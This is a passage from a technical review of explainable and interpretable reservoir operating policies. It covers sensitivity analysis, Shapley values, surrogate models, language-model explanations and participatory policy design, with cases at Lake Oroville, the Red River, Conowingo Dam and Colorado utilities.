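Few studies directly measure how much performance is lost by using a readable policy, and their results conflict. At Huanren, Xu and colleagues found that their deep Q-network generated markedly more electricity than a decision tree. In the electricity grid, the tree did better than the network, as did the best short formulas in the 2017 benchmark study. These results probably depend heavily on how well the researchers trained each policy, so none of them shows how readability affects performance in general.

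The most careful recent comparison for a real reservoir is *Comparing the Robustness of Forecast-Informed Reservoir Operating Policies* (Taylor, Brodeur and colleagues, 2026), which tests three policies that use forecasts to make room for floods at Lake Oroville in California. None of them is a neural network, so the study shows how much performance is lost by simplifying a forecast rule, but not how much is lost by giving up a black box.

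All three policies start from an ensemble, a set of forecasts that represents the range of possible inflows. Ensemble forecast operations lowers the lake according to an optimised curve of acceptable risk. Model predictive control recalculates the best series of releases every day. The simplest policy is a guide curve based on the total inflow forecast for the next one to five days. It uses the 70th percentile, the amount that 70 percent of the forecasts do not exceed.

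Suppose ten forecasts for the invented reservoir predict 5, 8, 10, 12, 15, 18, 20, 24, 35 and 60 units. The 70th percentile is 20, and the operator bases the release on that. If the largest forecast rose from 60 to 90, the release would stay the same. The rule therefore keeps errors in the most extreme forecasts from affecting the release, but a real warning also has no effect if only one or two forecasts contain it.

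The researchers measured how much empty space each policy needed at Oroville to get through past floods, scaled up to sizes expected once in 100, 200 or 300 years. The guide curve needed more space than simplified rules or model predictive control. CW3E (2026), a research centre at the University of California, San Diego, reports in its summary of the study that the simplified rules were less sensitive to forecast uncertainty. The results of model predictive control varied much more than those of the simplified rules when the researchers replaced the original forecasts with 100 artificial sets of similar quality.

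The policy most robust to forecast uncertainty was a version of ensemble forecast operations trained on artificial forecasts, so robustness can come from better training as well as from simple rules. The guide curve is simpler than the other policies and also uses shorter forecasts, of at most five days rather than up to 14. Some of its weakness may therefore come from having less information, and a readable rule with a longer forecast might need less space.

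### Where readable policies run into trouble

Trees become harder to read as the number of reservoirs grows. If each reservoir has seven possible actions, as in the Folsom example, five reservoirs have 7⁵ = 16,807 combinations. Ritter and colleagues avoided these combinations by setting one target for the whole system and then dividing it. But dividing it takes repeated calculations, and the model then calculates how many turbines each plant should run. Operators can understand each of the 12 numbers, but they would need a computer to find today's release.

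A distilled tree can become unreadable even when it controls only one machine. *ORCAID* (2026), which proposes a more compact kind of rule, asked language models to judge several readable copies of trained policies. One judge called a large decision tree a "high-resolution, data-driven lookup table" and concluded that it was a black box. Language models are a poor substitute for operators, but the criticism is fair, because a person can check any one path through a tree with hundreds of endings and still not understand its overall strategy.

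A readable rule can also rest on a hidden objective. In policy S, the weight on the electricity price is 0.033. Going from the cheapest month to the most expensive raises the generation target by only about 62 megawatts, whereas going from empty reservoirs to full ones raises it by about 1,200. The weight is small because the researchers had no access to the company's business strategy and so maximised energy instead of revenue. They included price so that the company could put its own objective into the search. An operator who doesn't know that the search maximised energy might conclude from the weight that price hardly matters on the Nechí.

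The choice of score can matter more than the form of the rule. At Oroville, the researchers used a weight to set how cautious a policy should be about relying on forecasts, and CW3E reports that changing this weight often affected the results more than switching to a different type of policy. A regulator who required a readable rule but didn't ask about the weight could therefore miss the more important decision.

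### Whether operators have tried them

Ritter and colleagues report that the operators of the Colombian dams had not been able to evaluate the rules fully, although talks with the company, Empresas Públicas de Medellín, were under way in 2020. The published results for policy trees at Folsom come from simulations. Guide curves are the closest to adoption. CW3E notes that rules similar to the one at Oroville are already being explored in updates of water control manuals. These curves are forecast rules in a familiar form, and engineers can write them without machine learning.

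Researchers have also done little to test whether people can read the policies. The 2025 study that defines fidelity is an exception. The researchers recorded participants' answers and response times as they worked out what a decision tree would do, then asked them to rate their trust in the tree from 1 to 5. Dam operators could take the same test with a tree and a four-bump policy that perform equally well in simulation. If they were much more willing to use the tree, that would be direct evidence that opacity holds back adoption.

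## Explaining a policy after it has been trained

Engineers can keep using an opaque policy and compute an explanation of its releases afterwards, called a post hoc explanation. This doesn't reduce the reservoir's performance, because the policy is unchanged. But the operator then depends on a second calculation, which can give a wrong explanation for a correct release.

### Sensitivity analysis

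Sensitivity analysis measures how much of the variation in a policy's releases comes from each input. The standard variance-based index is:

Sᵢ = Var( E[ u | xᵢ ] ) / Var(u)

Here u is the release and xᵢ is one input, such as storage. E[ u | xᵢ ] is the average release at a given value of that input while the other inputs vary. Suppose releases from the invented reservoir average 5 units when the lake is low and 17 when it is high, and the lake spends half its time at each level. Those two averages have a variance of 36. If the variance of all the releases is 100, storage alone accounts for 36 percent of it. The rest comes from the other inputs and from combinations of inputs.

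A single index for the whole year can mislead, since storage might decide the releases in February and hardly affect them in July. Quinn, Reed and colleagues (2019), in *What Is Controlling Our Control Rules?*, therefore tracked sensitivities through time for policies that run four reservoirs on Vietnam's Red River. Reed (2018), in *Conflict, Coordination & Control*, a talk on the same project, gives an approximate formula for the variance on a single day:

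Var(u) ≈ Σᵢ Σⱼ (∂u/∂xᵢ) (∂u/∂xⱼ) Cov(xᵢ, xⱼ)

The slope ∂u/∂xᵢ is the change in the release when input i rises slightly. Cov measures how much two inputs vary together, and an input's covariance with itself is its variance.

A computer can calculate the slopes of a policy made of bumps exactly. In the four-bump policy for the invented reservoir, the first bump is centred at a storage of 0.75 and has a width of 0.4, a height of about 0.6 and a weight of 20. When storage is 0.55, the slope of that bump is 20 × 0.6 × 2 × (0.75 − 0.55) / 0.4² = 30. A storage of 1 is a full lake of 100 units, so each extra unit of stored water adds about 0.3 units to this bump's part of the release.

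Suppose the slopes of all four bumps add up to 0.6 for storage and 0.8 for the inflow forecast. Storage has a variance of 100, the forecast has a variance of 25, and their covariance is 25. Storage contributes 0.6² × 100 = 36 to the variance of the release, and the forecast contributes 0.8² × 25 = 16. Their covariance adds 2 × 0.6 × 0.8 × 25 = 24, because large forecasts tend to come when the lake is already high. This is almost a third of the total of 76, and there is no obvious way to assign it to either input.

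### What drives releases on the Red River

The four Red River reservoirs protect Hanoi from floods, generate electricity and supply farms and cities. Quinn and colleagues used direct policy search to train policies with seven inputs: the storage in each reservoir, the forecast water level at Hanoi, and two numbers that encode the date. Each policy sets all four releases together, whereas the government's guidelines are if-then rules that set them one after another. In the dry season, for example, the guidelines call for no release from the Thac Ba reservoir when its storage is below a target, and a fixed minimum release otherwise.

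The guidelines use the same information as the trained policies, but some of the trained policies did better on every objective. According to Reed's slides, the guidelines did not protect Hanoi from a once-in-100-years flood. *Conflict, Coordination, & Control* (Quinn, Reed and colleagues, 2022), a later version of the talk, softened this to "barely". The guidelines do not regulate the periods between the flood and dry seasons, so the researchers filled those gaps with releases from one of their own optimised policies. The researchers therefore compared the trained policies with a reconstruction of the official rules, and the Red River's operators may have done something different.

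Reed's slides describe what drives the releases from Hoa Binh, one of the four reservoirs, under three policies.

| Policy | Conditions | Main influences on Hoa Binh's release |
|---|---|---|
| Best for floods | Flood season in wet years | Hoa Binh's own storage |
| Best for floods | Start of the dry season | Storage at Son La, upstream, becomes important |
| Best for floods | Return of the flood season | Forecast level at Hanoi becomes important |
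| Best for hydropower | Most years | More influence from storage at Tuyen Quang, a smaller reservoir |
| Best for hydropower | Dry years | Forecast level at Hanoi gains importance |
| Government guidelines | All seasons | None for long periods, otherwise almost only Hoa Binh's own storage |

The hydropower policy always keeps the largest reservoirs full and adjusts releases when storage changes in the smaller ones. Under this policy, all four reservoirs respond to the same inputs in a similar pattern. The guidelines coordinate only Son La and Hoa Binh, and base releases from Tuyen Quang and Thac Ba solely on each reservoir's own storage.

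An operator could use these results to check whether a trained policy makes sense. It seems reasonable for the Hanoi forecast to matter most as the flood season returns, when staff have to decide how much room to make for floodwater. If the forecast had mattered most in the middle of the dry season, they would have had reason to be suspicious of the policy.

However, slopes can miss sudden jumps. At an expected inflow of 14, the two-test tree in the previous section has a slope of zero, although raising the expected inflow by two units would more than double its release. Reed estimated the guidelines' slopes by slightly raising and lowering each input, so in some of the long periods when the guidelines showed no sensitivity, there may have been a threshold just beyond the changes tested.

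*What is controlling our control rules?* (Giuliani and Castelletti, 2018), an earlier summary of the project, concludes that managers need to move from static rule curves to policies that adapt. The simulated results support this, at least for the Red River. Quinn and colleagues also say that managers favour simple rules because complex policies are hard to interpret. Their analysis makes these policies easier to interpret, but it cannot show whether managers would then use them.

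### Shapley values

Sensitivity analysis describes how a policy usually behaves. A manager who asks why this week's release was 24 units needs an explanation of one decision. Shapley values, which come from game theory, provide this by dividing the release among the inputs:

φᵢ = Σ_C [ |C|! (n − |C| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(C ∪ {i}) − v(C) ]

There are n inputs, and C is any group of them that leaves out input i. The value v(C) is the average release when a program fixes the inputs in C at today's readings and lets the rest vary. The second bracket is the change in the average release when the program also fixes input i. The first bracket is a weight that makes the sum an average of these changes over every order in which the program could fix the inputs.

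Take early February at the invented reservoir, and leave the date out of the calculation. The policy's average release at that time of year is 12 units. With storage fixed at today's 55 the average is 15, and with the forecast fixed at today's 20 it is 17. With both fixed, the release is 24. There are two possible orders, so:

storage = ½ (15 − 12) + ½ (24 − 17) = 5

forecast = ½ (17 − 12) + ½ (24 − 15) = 7

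The two values add up to 12 units, the difference between the average release and today's. The operator can tell the manager that the high lake accounts for five of those units and the forecast for seven.

This simple explanation leaves out the interaction between storage and the forecast. Separately, storage adds 3 units and the forecast adds 5, which would bring the release to 20. The other 4 units are added only because the lake is high and the forecast is large at the same time. Shapley values split those 4 units equally between the two inputs, so the operator doesn't learn that the combination mattered, even though it may be the best reason for the release.

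The explanation also starts from the average February release of 12 units, while the manager wanted to know why the policy released more than the rule's 15. Zheng, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Compound Flood Forecasting with Evidence-Graded Explanations*, point out that the division depends on the starting point. An engineer could choose a starting point closer to the manager's question, but would need to tell the manager what it was.

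A program needs four averages for two inputs but would need more than a million for 20, so programs usually estimate Shapley values from a sample of the combinations. The most common tool is SHAP. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes one version that works with any model and another designed for neural networks. To explain a policy as a whole, researchers calculate the values for every step of one or more simulated runs.

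### Past operators and new recommendations

Water researchers use SHAP both on models that imitate operators' past decisions and on policies that recommend something new. An explanation of an imitating model describes the operators' habits but gives a manager no reason to change them.

Researchers built imitations of this kind for 30 reservoirs in the Upper Colorado River basin. They trained a neural network for each reservoir to predict the day's release from the previous seven days of storage, inflow, precipitation and temperature, and tested it on the last fifth of the record. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always predicting the average, every network scored at least 0.69. According to SHAP, precipitation and temperature had little influence on the predictions, while inflow mattered most at small reservoirs and storage at large ones. The importance of inflow at small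 reservoirs makes sense, because they have little room to store water and their operators have to release most of what flows in.

The researchers checked some of the rankings by training new networks with fewer inputs. At a reservoir where SHAP had ranked inflow and storage highly, inflow alone scored 0.66, storage alone 0.62, and the two together 0.92. At another, SHAP had ranked storage first, yet a network that used only storage predicted the releases poorly. At a third reservoir, which was large, the importance of storage rose and fell across the seven daily readings instead of fading as the readings got older. The researchers suspected that SHAP had ignored interactions between inputs. Another possible cause is that storage in a large lake barely changes overnight, so a network can predict equally well from almost any of the seven readings.

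If the staff at one of these dams had routinely kept the lake too full before storms, an accurate network would do the same. SHAP would correctly attribute the small releases to the inputs the staff had followed, but it would not show that the releases were dangerous.

*Adaptation Triggers and Indicator Interpretability for Dynamic Reoptimization of Reservoir Control Policies* (Sunkara, Herman and Giuliani, 2026) explains recommendations instead. The researchers trained two linked policies for Lake Oroville in California. An inner policy sets releases from the storage, the day of the year and a five-day inflow forecast. An outer policy uses thresholds for climate, demand and recent performance to decide when to reoptimise the inner one. The researchers trained the policies on some climate projections and tested them on others. The adaptive policies did at least as well as a historical benchmark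 on every objective, and their performance carried over to the test projections.

SHAP and sensitivity analysis showed that demand, flood costs and average annual flow had the most influence on when to reoptimise. If recent flood costs help to trigger an update, a regulator who knows this might object that the update could come only after the damage, and ask for a trigger that responds earlier.

In *Exploiting multi-objective reinforcement learning and explainable artificial intelligence*, Reed and Lau (2025) studied investments rather than releases. Six water utilities in the Research Triangle region of North Carolina cooperate on when to build new supplies. Planners usually compare such plans by a few averages over all the utilities and years, which can hide one utility's poor performance in a particular decade. Reed and Lau used SHAP at successive times to find which uncertain conditions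 made each utility's plan more or less robust. They also measured which information drove each utility's decisions during periods of stress. This could help the utilities decide what to monitor, although Reed and Lau's summary reports no trial in which managers used the results.

### Surrogate models

A surrogate is a simple model that imitates an opaque policy in a form people can read. A decision tree distilled from a neural network is a surrogate if the network still sets the releases.

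*ReShap* (2026) sets out a procedure for building surrogates. Engineers first run the trained policy many times and record each situation along with the action that the policy chose. They then calculate Shapley values for every recorded situation, to see which features drive the decisions. Finally, they fit decision trees and two kinds of regression to the full record. For the invented reservoir, a linear regression might come out as:

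release ≈ 2 + 0.2 × storage + 0.5 × forecast

In early February this gives 2 + 11 + 10 = 23, close to the policy's 24. An operator could do the sum without a computer and notice when a recommendation was unusual.

*ReShap* fits its surrogates to everything the policy did, instead of a small set of selected situations, so that they reflect the policy's actual behaviour. For a reservoir, a surrogate fitted this way can match the policy in almost every week and still get the floods wrong, which is also the drawback of measuring a distilled tree by its fidelity.

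An inaccurate tree is arguably more dangerous as an explanation of a network than as a replacement for it. Operators can read the rule the dam will follow if the tree sets the releases, but if it only explains the network, they may read one rule while the network applies another. Operators who used the electricity grid tree from the previous section to predict what their network would do would have been watching the wrong things.

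### Explanations across several objectives

Shapley values can attribute seven units of a release to the forecast, but they do not show an irrigation manager whether those units served flood safety or electricity generation. In *TREX*, Rajapakse, Rosero and Dusparic (2026) developed a way to find which parts of a policy's behaviour favour one objective at the expense of another. They tested it on three simulated robots. Two had to balance speed against energy use, and the third had to cover distance in two directions.

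The researchers ran a trained policy with three different sets of weights on the objectives, for 25 episodes each. They cut the runs into overlapping pieces of 20 steps and used a computer to group similar pieces. They then trained one copy of the policy on all the pieces, and further copies on all the pieces except one group. If a robot moves more slowly but uses less energy under a copy trained without long leaps, the original policy gains speed through long leaps.

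The same method could work for the invented reservoir. Suppose one group contains the weeks in which the policy lowers the lake before a storm. The full copy scores 100 for flood safety and 80 for water supply, and the copy trained without that group scores 70 and 84. Flood safety has fallen by 30 percent and water supply has risen by 5 percent. If the two objectives have equal weights, the group's score is:

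| 0.5 × 0.30 − 0.5 × (−0.05) | = 0.175

(The formula as published uses the first objective in both terms, which looks like a misprint.) A high score means the behaviour matters for the trade-off. An irrigation manager could learn from it that lowering the lake before storms reduces farmers' supply score by about 5 percent and prevents a much larger loss of flood safety.

A behaviour that helps both objectives equally scores zero. Rajapakse and colleagues designed the score this way because a fall in every objective may only mean that the copy had too little good training data. But some of the most important behaviour at a dam serves every objective. Keeping water from flowing over the top protects both the town and the water supply, and this method could rank it as unimportant. The method also explains copies of the policy, so it has the same weakness as a surrogate tree.

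Managers may be more interested in how a new policy differs from their current rule, but researchers have given this little attention. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* covers 29 works on summarising policies. Most present sequences of situations and actions, and only two focus on comparing policies.

### Language models that put policies into words

An operator might prefer to ask about a policy in ordinary language. *TalkToAgent* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2025) presents a system of five language-model agents that answers experts' questions about a trained policy. One agent matches the question to a suitable tool, such as an attribution method or a simulation. Others write, check and correct the code and explain the result. The system can report which inputs mattered, what the policy is expected to achieve, or what would happen under a different policy that the user describes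 in words. A dam operator could ask what would happen if the policy were more cautious about floods, or if staff followed the rule curve instead.

Kim and colleagues found that the system matched questions to the right tools with high accuracy. That accuracy is useful, but it does not measure whether experts understood the policy better afterwards.

*Explainable Hydrological Monitoring* (Slaimi and Scriney, 2026) uses a language model to describe predicted water levels, unusual readings and their plausible causes. Slaimi and Scriney report that this substantially improves transparency compared with ordinary numerical monitoring, but their summary does not mention a test with users. They worked with predicted water levels rather than recommended releases.

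A fluent explanation may be false. The policy's only inputs are storage, inflow and the date, so soil moisture cannot have been the reason it released 24 units. A language model might still attribute the release to already soaked ground, and this would sound reasonable to the operator because an experienced operator might well have released more water for that reason.

Some false statements in a written explanation are hard to spot. *Textual Explanations and Their Evaluations for Reinforcement Learning Policy* (2026) proposes extracting rules from the explanation and testing them. Suppose a language model writes that the policy releases more than 20 units whenever the lake is above 50 and the forecast is above 15. An engineer can run the policy in 10,000 such situations and count the exceptions. If there are 3,000, the explanation is a poor guide to the policy, even if it reads well.

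Language models can also choose releases themselves and give reasons. Arnold, Giuliani and Castelletti (2025), in *Can large language models replicate human decision-making in water system management?*, had one act as a reservoir operator and allocate water each month. Given no examples, it hedged against later shortages, and in some cases it did better than dynamic programming, especially when conditions changed. Its written reasoning used numbers and took account of risk, and a manager could read it easily.

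A model's written reasons may not be what produced its decisions. *Why2Speak* (2026) tested a language model that decides whether to intervene and states what kind of intervention is needed. Further training raised the agreement between the stated kind and the correct one from 0.378 to 0.474, but the paper warns that this does not show that the model's explanations reflect its internal reasoning. Researchers could detect the kind of intervention in the model's internal activity, but only after the model had written its explanation, so they may have been detecting only the text. A written reason can still be useful to a dam operator, who can check it against the forecast, but it is weak evidence of how the model will act in the next storm.

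### How an explanation can mislead

Most attribution methods are less reliable when inputs are correlated. To find the average release with only the forecast fixed, a program typically combines today's forecast with storage levels from many other days. In a basin where large forecasts come when the lake is already high, many of these combinations never occur. The policy was not trained on them, so the releases it chooses for them are largely arbitrary, yet they still affect the explanation.

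In the worked example, the average release with only the forecast fixed was 17. Suppose half of the combinations behind it were realistic and averaged 20, while the other half were nearly impossible and averaged 14. If the engineer leaves out the nearly impossible ones, the average rises to 20. If the other averages stay the same, storage then accounts for 3.5 units and the forecast for 8.5, instead of 5 and 7, even though the policy and its release have not changed. Using only realistic combinations can also mislead, because an input that the policy ignores can get credit for rising and falling with one that it uses.

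Even a perfect attribution would not show that the release was right. Shapley values describe only how the policy's release depends on its inputs. The forecast would be credited with the same seven units whether the policy had learned a sound lesson about second storms or picked up a coincidence in the training record. The values would also be the same if the engineers had set the flood penalty far too low or left a creek out of the simulator.

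Zheng and colleagues tested whether models' explanations match how water behaves. They trained four kinds of model to forecast water levels from rain, storm surge, tides and the operation of gates and pumps, then compared the models' explanations with a physical simulator. They reran each storm in the simulator with one change at a time, such as an extra inch of rain, a sea level one foot higher at the outlet, or a gate held shut. For each model, they divided the predicted change in peak level by the simulated change. A ratio of 1 means the model's prediction changes as much as the simulated level, and 0 means it does not change.

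On a simulated coastal drainage network, the results depended on what had changed:

| Change | Typical ratio, four models | Verdict on the explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Extra rain | 0.71 to 0.97 | Partly supported |
| Higher sea level at the outlet | 0 | Wrong |
| Gate, weir or pump held open or shut | 0 | Wrong |

In the simulator, changing the gate, weir or pump shifted the peak by more than a centimetre at 33 to 60 percent of the locations tested. In the models, the effects were confined to the immediate surroundings of each structure. Using a model to calculate the gate's effect would therefore have shown almost no difference in the rest of the network. That calculation would have been correct for the model, but the model had not learned what the gate does. On a second simulated network with valves, however, all four models captured more than half of the true effect.

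A model could forecast accurately and still have the problem. Two of the models were almost equally accurate on the coastal network, but when the researchers added rain, one predicted a lower peak in about a fifth of the cases where the simulated peak rose, ten times as often as the other. Records from real rivers were of limited help. More than half of the explanations of single gates, weirs and pumps that the simulator had shown to be wrong still passed a check based on observed floods. Each real flood happens only once, so nobody can observe what the water would have done if a closed gate had been open. Zheng and colleagues therefore classify explanations for real regions as impossible to check locally.

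These models forecast water levels and do not recommend releases, and both simulated networks were artificial. But engineers sometimes train release policies in a simulator that is partly a neural network, as Campo Carrera and Udias did for the Baba reservoir in Ecuador. They checked the simulator's accuracy on the operators' actual decisions. This does not show how well it predicts the effects of decisions the operators never made, which are the ones a new policy would recommend. Testing the simulator against a physical model, changing one release at a time, would give a manager better reason to trust it than an attribution chart would.

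### Whether explanations change operators' minds

*Streamflow Prediction with Uncertainty Quantification for Water Management* (2024) reports that the water agency working with the researchers named explainability as a key feature of interest for putting their streamflow model into use. This is more direct evidence than the citations about operators and black boxes, because the request came from a potential user. But the request concerned a forecast rather than a reservoir policy, and it doesn't show that the agency would refuse a model that lacked explanations.

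None of the water studies in this section reports measuring whether an explanation changed operators' trust or decisions. Quinn and colleagues analysed policies, the Upper Colorado researchers compared attributions with hydrological knowledge, and Zheng and colleagues state that their work had no human participants.

Researchers in other fields have worked out how to measure the effect of explanations on operators. *Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection* (2026) compares two ways of explaining warnings about attacks on drones. The researchers measured operators' trust with a standard questionnaire and recorded each operator's decision before and after they saw the explanation. They also distinguished operators who rightly accepted the computer's advice from those who gave up a correct judgement of their own.

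Dam operators could take the same kind of test. In each of a series of simulated weeks, they would choose a release, see the policy's recommendation with or without an explanation, and choose again. The simulator would show which release worked out better. Suppose the operators' first choice was better than the policy's in 20 weeks. If they kept that choice in 16 of the 20 without an explanation but in only 11 of the 20 with one, the explanation would have increased their trust in the policy and made their decisions worse.

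## Designing policies with operators and stakeholders

Explanations computed after training are for people who usually had no say in the policy. Operators, regulators and water users can also take part earlier, by deciding what the score rewards, pointing out what the simulator leaves out, and choosing one policy from the Pareto set. Taking part doesn't make the policy function easier to read, but it gives the people responsible for releases a policy they can defend.

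Suppose engineers offer three policies for the invented reservoir. In simulation, policy A floods the town once in 200 years and leaves farmers 12 units short in a dry summer. Policy B floods it once in 150 years and leaves them 6 units short, and policy C floods it once in 50 years and leaves them 5 units short. The town and the farmers meet and choose B, because moving from A to B halves the shortage and adds a little flood risk, while moving from B to C reduces the shortage by only one unit and triples the flood risk. If farmers complain in a dry August, the manager can remind them what they accepted and why. The manager still can't explain why policy B released 24 units in a particular week instead of 20. The agreement also doesn't bind anyone who wasn't at the meeting.

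### From objectives to a choice

The full process has six steps, and engineers need to work alone on only one of them:

1. **Agree on objectives and limits.** Operators, the dam's owner, regulators and water users decide what to measure and what no policy may do.
2. **Model current practice.** Engineers try to reproduce today's releases, and operators tell them what is missing, such as the gate that sticks.
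3. **Compute a Pareto set.** Engineers run the search.
4. **Show the trade-offs.** Engineers prepare the displays, and everyone from the first step examines them.
5. **Choose.** The people who answer for the dam pick a policy, ideally together with the users who will bear its costs.
6. **Revise.** Anyone who dislikes a result can ask for a new objective or limit, and the engineers search again.

People choose a policy after the search because, as Giuliani and colleagues point out, weighting their objectives first would require them to state their preferences before they know what is possible.

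### Conowingo Dam

Giuliani and colleagues worked through most of these steps for Conowingo Dam on the lower Susquehanna River. The power company Exelon ran the dam for hydropower. The reservoir also supplies the cities of Baltimore and Chester, cools the Peach Bottom nuclear plant and attracts boaters. A federal regulator requires minimum flows below the dam to protect fish, and in a drought these flows lower the reservoir, which hurts all the other users.

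The researchers wanted to overcome policy inertia and policy myopia. Policy inertia is resistance to changing how a dam operates. Policy myopia means considering so few objectives or options that people never see the ones that might change their minds. A rule curve can reflect both if engineers drew it decades ago for one or two purposes and nobody has redrawn it since.

They began with a baseline policy to represent current operation. They had only public flow records, so instead of fitting the policy to Exelon's decisions directly, they assumed that the company met the cities' and the nuclear plant's demands whenever the lake was high enough to reach their intakes, respected the minimum flows, and otherwise maximised its revenue. They then searched for the four-bump policy, with time and lake level as its inputs, that did this best. Its releases closely matched the flows measured below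 the dam in 1999, a dry year, although it exaggerated the peaks of spills. The match supports the assumption about Exelon's motives, but it covers only one year, and a company with somewhat different motives might have released similar amounts.

The researchers refined the baseline by letting the same kind of function also set the deliveries to the cities and the nuclear plant. An evolutionary search scored each candidate on six objectives, using the worst result in 50 synthetic years based on records from 1930 to 2001. It produced 1,490 policies, of which 841 beat the baseline on hydropower, the nuclear plant's supply, recreation and the environment all at once. They then discarded policies that fell below thresholds such as $60 million a year in revenue, and recommended one of the rest.

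| Objective | Better if | Baseline, 1999 | Baseline, worst synthetic year | Recommended policy, worst synthetic year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hydropower revenue (million $) | higher | 79 | 39 | 61 |
| Nuclear plant's demand met | higher | 85% | 63% | 92% |
| Shortage index for minimum flows | lower | 0.023 | 0.106 | 0.056 |
| Summer weekend days with enough water for boating | higher | 0% | 0% | 7% |
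| Baltimore's demand met | higher | 100% | 100% | at least 85% |
| Chester's demand met | higher | 100% | 100% | at least 90% |

Operation that looked good in 1999 was much more fragile than one year of results could show. However, the $22 million gain is for the worst year, and the average gain could be quite different. The search also trained the recommended policy on hard years, while the baseline came only from the historical record. Exelon's staff might have handled a bad year better than the baseline did, because they could have changed their approach partway through.

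Giuliani and colleagues also compared their policies with alternatives from a real negotiation. In 2002 the Susquehanna River Basin Commission, which coordinates competing demands for the river, brought the dam's users together to look for better ways to get through droughts. Using a simulation model, they considered whether the 800 cubic feet per second that leaks through the closed gates should count towards the minimum flow. One alternative counted the leakage automatically, except from April to June, when fish migrate. Another counted it only when the lake fell below a critical level. A third counted it in the same months as the first, but required a fixed minimum flow however little water was coming down the river.

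In the synthetic years, automatic credit did slightly better than the baseline, the critical-level rule did the same, and the fixed minimum did worse on many objectives. These results agreed with the negotiators' findings. But the differences were tiny. Revenue varied by less than half a million dollars across the baseline and the three alternatives, while the best policy for revenue in the Pareto set earned $74 million. On a chart of all six objectives, the baseline and the commission's alternatives almost overlapped. Giuliani and colleagues concluded that inertia had led to myopia, because the negotiators had explored only a small part of the range of possible policies.

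The comparison seems a little unfair to the negotiators, who had kept to existing agreements and legal limits. The researchers turned the minimum flow from a limit into an objective. The policies that scored best on that objective still allowed small, brief shortfalls in summer, so part of their advantage may have come from options the regulator would have had to approve first.

The researchers also made choices that the dam's users might have contested. They accepted cuts to Baltimore's and Chester's supply because both cities have other sources. They treated recreation as secondary because it was secondary in the baseline, even though other policies kept the lake high enough for boating on up to 85 percent of summer weekend days. The commission supplied the case and the alternatives. But Giuliani and colleagues do not report that the commission, Exelon or the cities took part in the study,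 or that anyone adopted the recommended policy.

### Workshops with Colorado water managers

*Participatory Framework for Assessment and Improvement of Tools (ParFAIT)*, published in 2017, responds to the low uptake of optimisation by proposing a way to involve managers. Researchers choose a promising tool, hold a workshop to learn how managers make decisions, use what they learn to build a realistic test case, and take the results to a second workshop. Smith, Kasprzyk and Dilling, in *Testing the potential of Multiobjective Evolutionary Algorithms (MOEAs) with Colorado water managers*, describe how this worked with six utilities from Colorado's Front Range, the populated strip along the eastern edge of the Rocky Mountains.

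At the first workshop, in February 2015, the managers described their options, goals and constraints. The researchers used these descriptions to invent Eldorado, a utility with two reservoirs, a mixture of water rights and a fast-growing population. They ran an evolutionary search for good long-term plans, each combining up to 13 measures, such as enlarging a reservoir, buying water from farmers or promoting conservation. The managers were judging investments rather than daily releases, but they faced the same task of choosing from a Pareto set.

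Nine managers from the six utilities attended the second workshop in June 2016. It began with 90 minutes of introduction and training, including practice on shopping lists that traded off cost, nutrition and pleasure. In most of the exercises that followed, each manager worked alone at a laptop to pick two of 20 plans for further study, then discussed the choice in a group of three.

When the researchers showed the managers results for four objectives instead of two, seven of the nine changed at least one pick from the same 20 plans, as one would expect if a narrow set of objectives had hidden options they would have preferred. But the study had no comparison group, and some managers might have changed their picks on a second look anyway.

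Smith and colleagues also report that the managers' choices diverged as they received more information. The counts only partly support this. With two objectives, the 18 picks fell on seven different plans, and with four objectives they fell on five. They spread to ten and then twelve plans only after the researchers had added a fifth objective (the frequency of lawn-watering restrictions) and a warmer climate. The harder problem may have divided the managers more than the extra information did.

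In the hottest scenario, every plan led to restrictions in at least five of 25 years, the most that Eldorado's policy allowed. Three managers stayed within the policy and accepted large sacrifices elsewhere. Four accepted one or two extra years of restrictions. The other two accepted nine years, reasoning that in such a climate lawns would have disappeared and customers would expect less. One manager described a related choice, between unreliable supply and higher bills, as "where do you want the pain to be in your system". Seeing the trade-offs helped the managers justify their choices but did not lead them to agree, and a real utility has to settle on a single plan.

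The managers mostly looked at the results first and then at the measures behind them. All of them were surprised by how the measures and results were related, and they asked why very similar plans performed so differently. A list of 13 measures is easy to read, but they could not see how the river system turned a plan into its results. An operator with a readable release policy could have the same difficulty.

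One manager, whose utility had recently used this kind of search in its planning, asked the others, "How much do you trust your model?" Some of the utility's surprising results had taught the staff something about their system, while others had come from model errors. This is a strong practical reason to involve the people who run a system, because they are the most likely to notice when a simulated result is impossible.

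In a survey afterwards, the managers rated the trade-off information 3.7 out of 5 for learning about their systems and 3.9 for planning, and nobody gave it less than 3. These ratings are favourable, but the exercise used an invented utility and nobody had to answer for the outcome. Managers from the two utilities with experience of the method said it was hard to keep staff trained. When consultants brought results once a month, many staff needed a refresher each time. Negotiations could also become difficult when the best plans left out a project that somebody had spent years developing. The managers agreed that getting a new tool accepted can take years and needs at least one champion inside the utility, preferably two.

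### A forecasting tool built with Northern Water

Northern Water, one of the six utilities, has since helped build a machine-learning tool for its own reservoirs. *Use of Machine Learning in the Aquatic Sciences* (Steele, 2026) describes how pumps bring cold water from deep in Lake Granby into the shallow Shadow Mountain Reservoir. The water then flows through Grand Lake and a tunnel under the mountains to the Front Range. Cooling the shallow reservoir may slow the growth of algae that would otherwise cloud Grand Lake. From July to early September, a committee from Northern Water, the federal Bureau of Reclamation, the county and other groups meets weekly to discuss operations.

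The committee's existing simulation takes days to run, so members cannot use it to answer questions during a meeting. Steele worked with the committee on a neural network that forecasts the reservoir's temperature for the next seven days under any pumping plan the members want to try. The users thought that the temperature of the top metre mattered for algae in general and the average temperature of the top five metres for diatoms, a group of algae, so the network forecasts both.

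It is a small network, with 21 inputs, two hidden layers of eight nodes and, by the same arithmetic as for the earlier networks, 266 adjustable numbers. Steele kept 2025 out of training, and in that year the network's next-day forecasts were off by an average of 0.34°C near the surface and 0.23°C over the top five metres. On a score for forecasts that give a range of outcomes, its error one day ahead was 13 percent lower than that of a forecast that assumed no change in temperature. Seven days ahead, its error was 62 percent lower near the surface and 77 percent lower over the top five metres.

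The users were sceptical of machine learning at first. Steele used Shapley values to show them that the network relied on inputs they would expect, such as recent water temperatures, air temperature near the surface and pumping at greater depth, and describes this analysis as central to addressing their doubts. This is more encouraging than the studies of explained release policies, which did not report users' reactions. But Steele does not report measuring trust before and after, and the same users had helped to design the tool, so we cannot tell how much of their confidence came from the explanation.

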